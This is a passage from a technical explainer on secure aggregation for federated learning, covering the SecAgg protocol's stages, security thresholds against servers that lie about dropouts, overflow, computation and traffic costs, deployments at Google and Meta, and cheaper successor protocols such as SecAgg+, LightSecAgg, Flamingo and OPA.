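Before the protocol starts, all parties know the threshold $t$, the modulus $R$ and the length of the update. In the variant for malicious servers, each client also has a signing key, and the others can check its signatures. The protocol then runs in five stages, or four if the server is assumed honest-but-curious.

1. Advertise keys. Each client creates two pairs of keys, one for masks and one for encryption, and sends the public halves to the server. In the malicious-server variant it signs them. Once at least $t$ clients have replied, the server sends everyone the full list.

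2. Share keys. Each client checks that the list has at least $t$ members and no repeated keys, and verifies the signatures if there are any. It draws its private seed and splits both the seed and its secret mask key into shares. It then encrypts one pair of shares for each other client, and the server delivers these packets without being able to read them. The encryption needs its own keys because the server may later rebuild a client's mask key.

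3. Send masked inputs. Each client can tell from the packets it received who completed stage 2. It computes its pairwise masks with only those clients, adds its private mask and its update, and sends the result. The server can add up these vectors as they arrive. It needs at least $t$ of them.

4. Check consistency, in the malicious-server variant only. The server sends each survivor the list of clients whose masked updates arrived. The survivors sign it and send it back, and the server passes on at least $t$ of the signatures.

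5. Unmask. In the malicious-server variant, each survivor first checks that at least $t$ clients signed the list it received. It then decrypts its stored packets and sends the server one share for every other client that completed stage 2, following the rule above. With shares from at least $t$ survivors, the server rebuilds the secrets, removes the remaining masks and reads the sum.

The effect of a dropout depends on when it happens.

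| Client disappears | Is its update in the sum? | What the server must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Before sharing its keys | No | Nothing, because nobody used a mask with it |
| After sharing keys, before sending its masked update | No | Its mask key |
| After sending its masked update | Yes | Its private seed, from the other clients' shares |

A client that drops out between stages 2 and 3 adds the most computation for the server, which has to regenerate the mask between the missing client and each surviving client.

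### What the security proofs cover

The 2017 theorem holds against an honest-but-curious server as long as fewer than $t$ clients collude with the server. If fewer than $t$ masked updates arrive, the server and its colluders don't learn a sum. Clients that collude without the server learn nothing about anyone else's update, whatever the threshold.

The proof builds the fake record described earlier by starting from a real one and replacing it piece by piece. It swaps the agreed encryption keys for random ones, then the encrypted shares for encrypted zeros, then the generated masks for truly random vectors. Noticing any of these swaps would require breaking the corresponding building block, such as the key agreement. At the end, the masked updates are random vectors with the right total, so the record contains nothing about the honest clients' data except that total.

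A malicious server can also lie about who dropped out, and this is why the threshold has to be high. To expose one client, the server needs $t$ shares of its mask key and $t$ shares of its private seed, so $2t$ in all. Each honest client gives out a share of only one of them, while each of the $n_C$ colluding clients can give both. At most $n + n_C$ shares are therefore available, and the attack fails if

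$$2t > n + n_C$$

Under this condition, the theorem for malicious servers guarantees that the server learns only a sum that includes inputs from at least $t - n_C$ honest clients. Bonawitz and colleagues derive two rules for the threshold from this. It must be more than half the cohort if the server acts alone, and more than two thirds if the server may collude with just under a third of the clients. For 300 clients, these rules give the thresholds of 151 and 201 mentioned earlier, which allow 149 and 99 dropouts.

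The threshold also depends on the consistency check. Suppose there are five clients and the threshold is three. Without the check, a malicious server can tell each client that two of clients 3, 4 and 5 have dropped out, varying the pair so that no client is told that it has dropped out itself. The server can then collect three shares of the mask key for each of clients 3, 4 and 5, along with the private seeds of clients 1 and 2. This reveals the sum of the updates from clients 1 and 2 alone, although the threshold is meant to guarantee that any sum includes at least three clients. With the check, the clients would notice that they had signed different lists.

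The check doesn't help if the threshold is too low. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) give examples for a related protocol in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* that also work against SecAgg. With four honest clients and a threshold of two, the server tells clients 1 and 2 that client 4 has dropped out, and tells clients 3 and 4 that everyone is present. Each list gets the two signatures it needs. Clients 1 and 2 then reveal client 4's mask key, clients 3 and 4 reveal its private seed, and the server can read client 4's update. With six clients, two of them malicious, even a threshold of four fails, because the malicious pair can sign both lists.

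The 2016 version by Bonawitz and colleagues had no consistency check. To protect against a server that lies about dropouts, it needed a threshold of two thirds of the cohort, or four fifths if the server could also read the memory of some clients. The consistency check therefore lets the protocol survive more dropouts, but it adds another exchange of messages during which clients can drop out.

The proof for malicious servers also needs a stronger assumption, that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, called a random oracle. It needs this because the server can wait for the masked updates before deciding which clients to declare dropped, so the fake record in the proof has to contain masked updates before anyone knows what sum they must produce. Cryptographers widely accept the random-oracle idealisation, but no real hash function fully satisfies it.

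### Why clients need authenticated identities

All of this assumes that the keys in stage 1 belong to the other clients. The server delivers those keys, so if clients can't check them, it could replace every one with its own. A client would then encrypt all the shares of its two secrets for the server, which could rebuild the secrets and unmask the update. No choice of threshold would prevent this, because the server would hold every share.

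The malicious-server variant relies on an independent registry, called a public key infrastructure, in which each client can record a signing key only for itself. Clients sign the keys they advertise and reject any advertised key with a bad signature. After that, the server can still withhold messages or lie about dropouts, but it can't read, change or forge what clients send each other.

If the operator can register fake phones, each fake counts as a colluding client in the condition above. Without a registry, clients have to trust the server while it distributes the keys. Bonawitz and colleagues defended this in 2016 by arguing that the code for that step is small enough for outsiders to audit or for the operator to run on trusted hardware. They added that an attacker who breaks in after the key exchange can't unmask the updates, even with a full log of earlier messages.

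Building the stronger variant takes more than adding signatures to the weaker one. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) tests both kinds of protocol on recordings of brain activity. Its stronger protocol adds signatures, consistency checks, commitment checks and acknowledgements, and the paper reports higher overhead for it.

### What goes wrong in operation

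The most visible failure occurs when too few clients remain. The server can't unmask a partial result, so it must discard the masked updates and start again with new keys. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secaggplus_workflow* (2025), this produces the error "Insufficient available nodes" during the first three stages. If too few shares arrive at the end, the error is "Not enough shares to recover secret". In both cases the round stops and the model is unchanged. Flower sets no time limit by default, so the server waits for a reply to every message, and a single unresponsive phone could stall a round.

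If rounds keep failing, the operator may be tempted to lower the threshold. Flower accepts thresholds as low as two shares for any cohort size, and prints no warning that a low threshold undermines the protection against a server that lies about dropouts. Its four stages also leave out the consistency check, so it doesn't offer the malicious-server variant at any threshold.

Repeated failures can also come from sabotage. One malicious client can send malformed packets that cause others to abort until fewer than $t$ remain. It can also submit a false share during unmasking. If the server uses that share, it rebuilds the wrong secret and subtracts the wrong mask, which turns the sum into random-looking numbers. The operator can easily see that the result is useless and repeat the round with other clients, but SecAgg doesn't identify the culprit. Bonawitz and colleagues left that to future work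 because assigning blame often takes several more rounds of messages.

Inconsistent survivor lists are harder to notice. In the honest-but-curious variant they cause no error, and a client cannot detect that others received a different list. In the malicious-server variant, clients that find a signature on a different list refuse to unmask, which looks to the operator like many clients suddenly dropping out in the last stage. A software fault that sends two versions of the list would have the same effect as an attack, so the operator should compare the signed lists before retrying.

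Overflow happens when the true sum is too large for the modulus. If client 3 in the example held 25 instead of 11, the true total would be 37, but the server would read 5. A masked value that wraps around does no harm, as when client 1's 34 became 2. Only the final total has to fit. If each client's values run from 0 to $R_U - 1$, a modulus of

$$R = n(R_U - 1) + 1$$

is always large enough. By this rule, three clients who calculate modulo 32 may hold values of at most 10. The 11 in the example is too large, and the sum came out right only because the other two values were small.

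Overflow also produces no error message, only wrong parameters in the new model. Flower's default settings leave room for 1,024 clients, and its code warns the operator if the number of shares per client is set higher than that. But in the sparse variant of the protocol, a client shares its keys with only some of the others, so there can be fewer shares per client than clients. A cohort of 5,000 clients with 101 shares each would overflow without warning.

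The parameter range is also hard to choose because engineers see only the sum, after any distortion has happened. Too narrow a range cuts off large changes, while too wide a range makes the rounding coarse. Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, use the sum to find a good setting. Each client applies the same random rotation to its update, which spreads the values so that the entries of the sum follow a bell curve. When some entries overflow, the ends of the curve fold back into the middle. The server estimates the original curve from this folded shape and adjusts the size of the rounding steps for the next round, without asking clients for more information.

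They tested this on a small image classifier, with ten clients per round and only 256 possible values for each entry of the sum. Settings that avoided nearly all overflow made the rounding too coarse, so they gave lower accuracy than settings that allowed a little overflow. *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) likewise found that a smaller safety margin made more parameters overflow but was not strongly linked to accuracy. An operator who wants to save bandwidth can therefore try a modulus below the guaranteed-safe size, as long as someone monitors the model's accuracy.

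## Estimating the cost of a round

SecAgg increases the computation, traffic and storage that each round requires, and it makes clients wait for one another. The first three increases depend mainly on the cohort size $n$ and the vector length $m$, the number of parameters in an update.

### Computation and storage

In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues worked out how each cost grows. Leaving out constant factors, they found:

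| | Each client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $n^2 + mn$ | $mn^2$ |
| Traffic | $n + m$ | $n^2 + mn$ |
| Storage | $n + m$ | $n^2 + m$ |

The $n^2$ term in a client's computation comes from splitting its two secrets into shares for all the other clients. The $mn$ term comes from expanding one seed per partner into a mask of $m$ numbers, which is nearly all of the work for any realistic model. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, $n^2$ is a million and $mn$ is a billion. The server needs only modest storage because it adds each masked update to a running total and keeps only that total and the shares.

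The server's $mn^2$ is a worst case, and dropouts decide how close a round comes to it. Suppose $d$ clients disappear after sharing their keys but before sending their masked updates. The server then regenerates one private mask for each survivor and one pairwise mask for every combination of a survivor and a missing client, which makes

$$(n-d)(1+d)$$

masks of length $m$. In a cohort of 500, that is 500 masks if everybody stays and 22,950 if 50 clients leave.

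The team's prototype shows the same jump. They ran single-threaded Java code on a 3.5 GHz workstation, with vectors of 100,000 entries, and made every dropout happen at the most expensive moment. These times leave out the network:

| Clients | Dropouts | Time per client | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 0.85 s | 2.0 s |
| 500 | 10% | About the same | 62 s |
| 500 | 30% | About the same | 143 s |
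| 1,000 | None | 1.7 s | 4.9 s |
| 1,000 | 10% | About the same | 181 s |
| 1,000 | 30% | About the same | 414 s |

Based on the mask count, raising dropouts from 10% to 30% with 500 clients should have multiplied the running time by 2.3, and it did. Doubling the number of clients at 10% dropouts should have multiplied it by almost four, but multiplied it by only 2.9. Almost all the time went into expanding seeds, so a faster pseudorandom generator would help more than any other improvement to the code.

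The team also ran the protocol between data centres, with fewer than 1% of clients failing. The server took 14.7 seconds for 500 clients and 27.9 seconds for 1,000. The vectors in this test had wider entries, so the times aren't directly comparable with the table, but much of the increase must be network delay and waiting. Phones on home wi-fi would probably be even slower.

### Where the extra traffic comes from

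Over a whole round, a client sends or receives $2n$ public keys, $4(n-1)$ encrypted shares and, during unmasking, another $n$ shares. That is $7n-4$ items, which Bonawitz and colleagues count at 256 bits each. The client also uploads its masked vector, and each entry of that vector must be wide enough to hold the sum over the whole cohort. For 16-bit values, the traffic grows by a factor of

$$\frac{256(7n-4) + m\lceil \log_2 R \rceil}{16m}$$

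compared with sending the vector openly, where $R$ is the modulus from the previous section.

For $2^{10}$ clients and $2^{20}$ values, the published factor is 1.73. A sum of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits needs 26 bits, and 26/16 is 1.625. The keys and shares come to about 1.8 million bits, against 16.8 million for the open vector, which adds 0.109. The other published factors work out the same way:

| Clients | Values | Bits per value | From wider values | From keys and shares | Total |
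|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | $2^{20}$ | 26 | 1.625 | 0.109 | 1.73 |
| $2^{14}$ | $2^{24}$ | 30 | 1.875 | 0.109 | 1.98 |
| $2^{14}$ | $2^{20}$ | 30 | 1.875 | 1.750 | 3.62 |

The last row combines a very large cohort with a fairly small model, so the keys and shares take up almost as much room as the data. In the other two rows, most of the extra traffic is spare bits that keep the sum from overflowing. The calculation leaves out signatures and the consistency check, which add a little traffic, and the model download, which is the same with or without SecAgg.

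A better protocol could shrink the keys and shares but not the masked vector. *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that each client must upload at least as many symbols as the sum contains. The proof assumes that the server needs the exact sum and that the updates are uniformly random, so a client cannot compress them. Real updates have patterns that allow compression, but masking makes those patterns hard to exploit.

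### Turning an update into integers

As the previous section explained, clients must turn their updates into whole numbers before they mask them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google's phones do the conversion:

1. The phone clips its update to a fixed length $C$, which differential privacy requires anyway.
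2. It multiplies every entry by a large constant $s$, so that less is lost in rounding later.
3. It applies the same random rotation as every other phone in the round, to spread the update's length over all parameters.
4. It limits each entry to the range from $-C_\infty$ to $C_\infty$, where $C_\infty = \lceil 2sC\log(m)/\sqrt{m}\,\rceil$. After the rotation, hardly any entry should fall outside this range.
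5. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the result is right on average. For example, 37.2 becomes 37 with a probability of 80% and 38 with a probability of 20%. If the rounded update has become too long, the phone rounds again.
6. It adds $C_\infty$ to every entry, which makes them all non-negative, and reduces them modulo $M = 2C_\infty n + 1$.

The server later subtracts the added constants from the sum, undoes the rotation and divides by $s$. Take one entry, three phones and $C_\infty = 100$, so that $M = 601$. The phones hold −37, 12 and 80 and submit 63, 112 and 180. The server receives 355 and subtracts 300 to get 55, the correct total. The sum can't exceed 600, so it can't wrap around.

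Without the rotation, a single entry could be as large as $sC$. For a model with 6.4 million parameters, the rotation makes the range about 80 times narrower, which saves roughly six bits of bandwidth per parameter. In the training runs that Xu and colleagues report, the phones skipped the limit in step 4, but the modulus was large enough to keep the chance of a wrap-around below $2 \times 10^{-27}$.

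Rounding can make an update slightly longer than $C$, and the server then has to add slightly more noise for the same privacy guarantee. A larger constant $s$ makes this effect negligible, but each doubling of $s$ adds about one bit per parameter to every upload.

### Why compression works badly under a mask

Systems that send unmasked updates usually compress them. The most familiar method is entropy coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones, as a zip file does. This can't shrink a masked vector, because all values in it are equally common. Encoding before masking doesn't work either, because the server would have to decode each update before adding them, which the masks prevent. *ScionFL* (2022) describes it as unclear how to combine such codes with efficient secure aggregation.

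Clients can still use fewer bits per value, but the extra bits needed to hold the sum don't shrink with the values, so secure aggregation then increases the upload by a larger factor. *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning* calls these extra bits the "price of security" and puts them at no more than $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ per parameter, or 13 for 6,500 clients. Adding 13 bits increases the upload from 16 to 29 bits per parameter with 16-bit values, a factor of 1.8, and from 4 to 17 bits with 4-bit values, a factor of more than 4.

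Secure aggregation increases communication most when the data is sparse. In *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation*, Chen, Özgür and colleagues (2022) study a simple case in which each user holds one item from a list of $d$ possible items and the server wants to count them. Without secure aggregation, a user can send its item in $\log_2 d$ bits, which is about 20 bits for a million items. Under ordinary secure aggregation, each user must send a masked counter for every item on the list, which takes about 10 million bits if there are 1,000 users. They prove that a better encoding needs on the order of $n \log d$ bits per user for $n$ users, or about 20,000 bits in this example if we ignore constants, and that no encoding can improve on that order if the server is to learn the exact counts. Even the best method therefore requires each user to send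 about 1,000 times as many bits as it would without secure aggregation.

The compression methods that work with masking are linear, meaning that decompressing the sum gives the same result as decompressing every update and then adding. Clients can share a rounding scale for each layer, or all send the same randomly chosen subset of parameters. They can also send sketches, which are short lists of random combinations of the entries. *Lossy Compression for Sparse Aggregation* (2026) describes a related technique that recovers any vector with $k$ non-zero entries from about $2k$ such combinations. But if 1,000 clients each change $k$ parameters with no overlap, the sum has $1{,}000k$ non-zero entries, and every client has to send enough combinations to recover the whole sum.

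Some popular compression methods suit phones poorly even without secure aggregation. They send only the largest entries of an update and make each client store the rest to send later, but as *ScionFL* points out, a phone may take part only once.

### How differential privacy lowers the limit

Noise changes the calculation, because clients needn't send detail that the noise will drown out anyway. Chen, Choquette Choo and colleagues (2022), in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, consider clients that add noise together under secure aggregation. To match the best accuracy that a trusted server could reach at the same ε, each client has to send about

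$$\min(n^2\varepsilon^2,\; m)$$

bits, apart from logarithmic factors, and a scheme based on random projections achieves this. Earlier schemes needed on the order of $m\log(m/\varepsilon^2)$ bits. Stronger privacy therefore means less traffic.

The first term matters only for small cohorts. With 100 clients and ε = 1, it is 10,000 bits, far below one bit per parameter for any model size used on phones. With 6,500 clients it is 42 million bits, so the limit for a model with 6.4 million parameters is the second term, roughly one bit per parameter. That is still much less than 29 bits, although the logarithmic factors could offset part of the difference.

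In experiments, the team needed less than 1.78 bits per parameter without losing accuracy on the test data. In slides on the same work, Choquette-Choo, Chen and colleagues report 0.24 bits per parameter for a handwriting model with 100 clients per round. They achieved this by using 12 bits per value, sending sketches 50 times shorter than the update, and accepting an accuracy loss of up to 1%. Even without noise, they could compress the updates of a word-prediction model about threefold if they accepted a 4% loss. Designers can therefore reduce traffic more than any other part of the overhead if they accept noise or a slightly worse model.

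### A keyboard model with 6,500 clients

Google aims for at least 6,500 phones per round when it trains keyboard models with differential privacy, because the server divides the sum by the number of clients, which also shrinks the noise. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round to training with 6,500 phones and 13 times as much noise, and the models were about equally good. A larger cohort therefore allows stronger privacy with almost no loss in model quality, but it takes more computation.

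Suppose such a cohort ran the 2017 protocol on Google's largest model of this kind, with 6.4 million parameters. Google doesn't do this. Daly and colleagues report that it uses a more efficient protocol for its keyboard models. The example shows why it needs one. It assumes that:

- clients hold 16-bit values, so a sum over 6,500 of them needs 29 bits
- all clients belong to one sum, and each pair shares a mask
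- nobody compresses anything
- all dropouts happen after clients share their keys and before they upload.

The masked upload is 6.4 million values of 29 bits each, or 23.2 MB. Keys and shares add about 1.5 MB. Sending the 16-bit values without masking would take 12.8 MB, so secure aggregation makes the total traffic 1.9 times as large. Few people would notice the difference on unmetered wi-fi.

The computation is far worse, because each phone shares a mask with 6,499 others. Each mask is as long as the upload, so the phone has to generate 6,499 × 23.2 MB, or about 151 GB, which is about as much data as the server receives from the entire cohort. At the speed of the 2017 prototype, which ran on a workstation, this would take about nine minutes. The phone doesn't have to store the masks, because it can add each one to its update as soon as it generates it.

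If no clients drop out, the server regenerates only the 6,500 private masks, which also total about 151 GB. If 10% drop out, it has to regenerate the 3.8 million masks between the 650 missing clients and the 5,850 remaining ones, which total 88 TB. One thread running at the prototype's speed would need five to six days. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and a modern generator would be faster, but the server would have to repeat it in every round, and training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

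Yi and colleagues also calculated the minimum amount of randomness that clients need to hide their updates, which is far less than SecAgg uses. If up to a third of the 6,500 clients may collude with the server, the whole cohort needs about 9,700 random vectors, while SecAgg's client pairs generate 21 million. But the calculation assumes that no client drops out, so a protocol based on it can't replace SecAgg on phones as it stands.

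### Google's answer in 2019

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google ran on about 10 million phones a day. It reports that the quadratic costs, especially the server's computation, limited a secure sum to hundreds of users in practice. This limit rarely affected accuracy at the time, because most models improved little with more than a few hundred phones per round. Differential privacy later made larger cohorts attractive.

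Google avoided the limit by splitting the cohort. Separate server processes each ran the protocol with their own group of phones, and engineers could set a minimum group size. Another process then added the groups' sums without any cryptography. For the keyboard example, 13 groups of 500 would change the costs as follows:

| | One sum over 6,500 | 13 sums over 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per value | 29 | 25 |
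| Masked upload per phone | 23.2 MB | 20 MB |
| Pairwise masks per phone | 151 GB | 10 GB |
| Pairwise masks for the server, 10% dropouts | 88 TB | 5.9 TB |
| Clients in each sum the server sees, 10% dropouts | 5,850 | 450 |

At the prototype's speed, a phone would now need about 45 seconds to generate its masks.

The last row shows the loss of privacy. The server sees 13 partial sums, and each one hides a client among about 450 others instead of almost 6,000. If the phones jointly add the noise for differential privacy, the noise in each partial sum also has only 28% of the standard deviation planned for the total. The model still has the full protection against people who receive it when it is finished, but the partial sums have less protection against an attacker inside the server. To protect every partial sum fully, each phone would have to add 3.6 times as much noise, which would make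 the model worse. An operator who states a cohort size should therefore also state the size of the smallest group.

### Waiting for other clients

Clients would still have to wait even if masking added no overhead. A synchronous round can't start until enough phones are available, or end until enough have reported. Google's server sets a time limit for both stages and abandons the round if too few phones respond. Availability varied fourfold over the day in one mainly American population, because phones are more likely to be idle and charging at night.

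The server typically invited 130% of the phones it needed, to allow for dropouts and slow phones. Between 6% and 10% dropped out on average. In the logs for one group of phones, 75% of training sessions succeeded, 2% were cut short, and 22% finished training but reported too late. Whole rounds failed too rarely to show up on a three-day chart.

Inviting extra phones adds work for the server under SecAgg if clients exchange keys before they train, because the server treats every late phone as a dropout at the stage when dropouts create the most work. In the keyboard example, the server would invite 8,450 phones, cut off 1,950 of them, and then have to regenerate about 300 TB of masks even if no phone failed. If clients exchange keys only after training, the slowest phones never enter the protocol, but the phones that finish first have to stay connected while others finish training.

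Daly and colleagues, looking back on this system in 2024, describe the waiting as an engineering problem as well as a delay. Phones that wait are more likely to drop out, which causes more failures later in the round. Time limits also produce errors during normal operation, so engineers can't easily tell a real fault from a round that was short of phones. Small changes in one place can push a round below a threshold and have large effects elsewhere. A/B tests become unreliable too, because phones in a shared round affect each other, which violates the tests' assumption that the two groups don't interact.

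The clearest measurements of time spent waiting for slow phones come from Meta's *PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which trained a word-prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. The slowest phones took more than 100 times as long as the fastest, partly because people with slow phones often had more training data. With 1,000 phones per round and no extra invitations, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone took to train.

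When the server invited 30% more phones and ignored the slowest, the time for a million client updates fell from 131 hours to 19. This also biased the model against the people whose updates the server discarded. Perplexity, an error measure for language models, rose from 48 to 73 for the clients with the most data.

Larger cohorts helped little. Doubling the number of phones training at once from 1,300 to 2,600 shortened training by 17% and increased communication by 73%. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, found the same pattern in simulations, where the benefit usually levelled off between 10 and 50 clients per round. Very large cohorts could also make training collapse. With settings tuned for 10 clients, a handwriting model collapsed in 80% of runs with 800 clients and in none with 10. Clipping the updates prevented every collapse,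 and clients can clip their own updates before they mask them.

### How much of the waiting is due to secure aggregation

The measurements from Meta and the simulations don't include any overhead from cryptography. Huba and colleagues' experiments compare synchronous and asynchronous training, both without secure aggregation. Slow phones, discarded updates and the small benefit of larger cohorts would remain even if Google or Meta let the server see every update. Daly and colleagues attribute Google's synchronous design partly to its training algorithm and only partly to secure aggregation.

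SecAgg itself adds mask computation, wider values and extra message exchanges to a synchronous round. Instead of uploading its update and leaving, a phone has to take part in at least four exchanges, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. Nobody in these accounts measured that delay separately in production. Xu and colleagues report only that training with secure aggregation was "notably slower", and those runs also used a different system configuration, so the cryptography may not explain the whole difference.

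SecAgg also rules out asynchronous training, because its clients need a fixed list of partners before they can compute their masks. In Meta's asynchronous system, each phone reports whenever it is ready, another takes its place at once, and the server changes the model after every 100 updates or so. With many phones training at once, this reached the same accuracy about five times as fast as synchronous training, with an eighth of the communication and without the bias against slow phones. Meta therefore used trusted hardware instead of SecAgg for secure aggregation, although Huba and colleagues mention a newer cryptographic method that might also overcome some of SecAgg's limitations.

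The waiting is therefore a drawback of secure aggregation only if the operator would otherwise train asynchronously. A consortium of ten hospitals that trains in fixed rounds anyway loses only the time for a few more messages. A company with 100 million phones could lose most of its training speed.

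## Choosing a cheaper protocol

SecAgg requires a lot of computation and communication because every client shares masks with every other client, the server has to regenerate masks when clients drop out, and the whole cohort takes part in several exchanges per round. Later protocols reduce one or more of these sources of overhead, many of them by moving work, and often trust, from the whole cohort to a few helpers.

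### Fewer partners for each client

*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) keeps SecAgg's masks but has each client share them with only a small random group of other clients, called its neighbours. Later papers call this protocol SecAgg+. Only the neighbours hold shares of a client's two secrets, and the rest works much as in SecAgg.

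Whether this is safe depends on the graph in which each client is a point and a line joins any two clients that share a mask. Clients that collude with the server or drop out are excluded, because the server can learn all their pairwise masks. If the remaining points form two groups with no line between them, the masks cancel within each group, and the server can read two sums instead of one. If one group is a single client, the server can read that client's update.

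In a random graph, the likeliest way for this to happen is that one client loses all its neighbours. If a fraction $q$ of the cohort colludes or drops out, a client with $k$ neighbours loses all of them with a probability of about $q^k$. To keep the chance of this happening to any of $n$ clients below $2^{-\kappa}$, each client needs roughly

$$k \ge \frac{\log_2 n + \kappa}{\log_2 (1/q)}$$

neighbours. The number grows only with the logarithm of $n$ because each extra neighbour multiplies the risk by $q$. Suppose 40% of a cohort of 1,000 colludes or drops out. With 10 neighbours each, somebody would be exposed in about one round in ten. With 40 neighbours, it would happen about once in 8 trillion rounds. For $\kappa = 40$, a cohort of 6,500 needs 40 neighbours by this formula, and a cohort of 65,000 needs 43.

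The number of shares needed to rebuild a secret must also be high enough, because a client can by chance draw many colluding neighbours. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 clients collude, each client has 40 neighbours, and 20 shares rebuild a secret. In about one round in 50, some client will have at least 20 colluding neighbours, and the server can then unmask its update. Requiring 30 shares reduces this to about one round in ten billion. But the server then can't finish if any client loses more than 10 neighbours, which at a dropout rate of 5% would happen in about one round in 350.

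*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives each client $4\log_2 n$ neighbours, or about 40 for 1,000 clients, and reports that this meets the conditions in the original paper. In the keyboard example from the previous section, with 6,500 phones and 6.4 million parameters, each phone would have about 51 neighbours. It would generate 1.2 GB of masks instead of 151 GB, which would take about four seconds instead of nine minutes at the old prototype's speed. With 10% dropouts, the server would regenerate about 0.8 TB of masks instead of 88 TB, in a little over an hour instead of five to six days.

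SecAgg+ doesn't reduce the waiting. Ma and colleagues count six exchanges per round in the version designed to protect against a malicious server, and all clients take part in them. They also point out that this version gives a weaker guarantee. If 20% of 5,000 clients collude and 20% drop out, a malicious server can learn the sums of two separate subsets of the cohort instead of one total.

### Recovering one mask instead of many

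In 2022, So and colleagues published LightSecAgg to reduce the overhead of handling dropouts. Each client draws one private mask instead of pairwise masks, splits the whole mask into shares, and gives one share to every other client. Each client then uploads its masked update. Each surviving client adds up the shares it holds from clients whose updates arrived, and sends the server only this total. Adding shares of different masks produces a share of the masks' sum, so the server can rebuild that sum without learning any single mask.

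Suppose three clients draw the masks 6, 17 and 25, working modulo 37, and any two shares are enough to rebuild a mask. Each client hides its mask in a line, as in the earlier example of secret sharing, with slopes 20, 5 and 3. For the first two masks, client 1 holds the shares 26 and 22, and client 2 holds 9 and 27. If client 3 drops out before uploading, client 1 sends 26 + 22, which is 11 modulo 37, and client 2 sends 9 + 27 = 36. The server calculates 2 × 11 − 36 = −14, or 23 modulo 37, which is the sum of the masks 6 and 17, without needing to know anything about client 3's mask.

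In LightSecAgg, the server rebuilds one mask however many clients drop out, but clients send more data because a mask is as long as an update. The protocol limits this extra data by packing several pieces of the mask into each share. If any $u$ shares must be enough to rebuild a mask and $c$ colluding clients must learn nothing about it, each share is $1/(u-c)$ as long as the mask. With 1,000 clients, each client's shares total about 2.5 times the length of its update when $u = 700$ and $c = 300$, and 10 times its length when $u = 550$ and $c = 450$. Clients can send the shares before they finish training, so this traffic need not delay the round much.

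Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) point out in *Willow* that LightSecAgg is designed for clients and servers that follow the protocol. An operator worried about a malicious server needs a different protocol.

### Keeping the setup from one round to the next

SecAgg and SecAgg+ need new keys and shares in every round. If Anna drops out of round 1, the server rebuilds her pairwise masks. If she then used the same masks in round 2, the server could collect the shares of her private seed and read her update.

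In Flamingo, each pair of clients shares a long-term secret and derives a new seed from it for every round. The server learns only the seeds for one round and can't work out the long-term secret from them. Clients look up each other's public keys in a directory and use a shared random string to determine their neighbours, so they don't need to exchange messages before they upload.

The decryptors that help remove the masks are about 60 randomly chosen clients. They first create a public key together, in such a way that each holds only a share of the matching private key. A round then has three steps:

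1. Each client uploads its masked update. It attaches its pairwise seeds, encrypted with the decryptors' public key, and one encrypted share of its private seed for each decryptor.
2. The decryptors sign and compare lists of who dropped out. They stop if the lists differ, if too many clients are missing or if the remaining clients no longer form a connected graph.
3. For each client, they help the server decrypt either the pairwise seeds or the private seed, but never both.

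In Flamingo, an ordinary client can leave after step 1. In a test with 1,000 clients and 16,000 entries per update, Flamingo's server needed about 2.5 seconds of processing per round, compared with 1.4 seconds for SecAgg+. But Flamingo finished ten rounds, including setup, three times as fast because the server waited for clients less often. In full training runs with 128 clients per round, it was about five times as fast as SecAgg+ and took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as training with no protection.

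Flamingo can also stop Pasquini's attack, in which the server sends its target a different model from everyone else's. Each client mixes a fingerprint of the model it received into its pairwise seeds. If two neighbours received different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets a useless sum. Like comparing copies of the model, this doesn't help if every client gets the same altered model.

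The drawback is that clients must trust the decryptors. The server needs answers from only about a third of them, so if it colludes with about 20 of the 60, it can unmask every client in the rounds they serve. If 10% of the population colludes, a random draw of 60 contains 20 or more colluders about once in a million draws. If the operator can register fake clients until they make up 30% of the population, about one draw in three contains that many. The analysis also assumes that the attacker chooses which clients to compromise before it knows which ones are decryptors.

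Flamingo also fixes the set of clients before training starts and uses the random string to choose which of them take part in each round. That suits institutions better than phones, which aren't always available.

*LERNA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also reuses a setup, but a much larger one. For 20,000 clients and 50,000 entries, the setup requires about 2 GB of traffic per client before the first round.

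### One message per client

Pairwise masks need a fixed list of partners, so clients have to wait for a cohort to gather. In an example from Bell-Clark and colleagues, 10 suitable clients contact the server per second, so gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first ones may have left by then. If each client instead uses a mask that doesn't depend on anyone else, it can upload and leave. The server then needs the sum of the masks, which a committee can supply with little work if the masks come from short secrets that can be added.

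Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, short for One-shot Private Aggregation, use a pseudorandom generator $G$ for which

$$G(s_1 + s_2) \approx G(s_1) + G(s_2)$$

In one version, the generator multiplies the seed by a large public matrix and rounds off the low-order digits of the result. Without the rounding, anyone who knew enough entries of a mask could find the seed by solving a system of linear equations, but no feasible method is known for recovering it from rounded entries. The rounding makes the sum slightly wrong. For example, 2.6 and 3.7 add up to 6.3, but rounding both down first gives 5. Clients therefore leave a few spare bits in each value to absorb the error.

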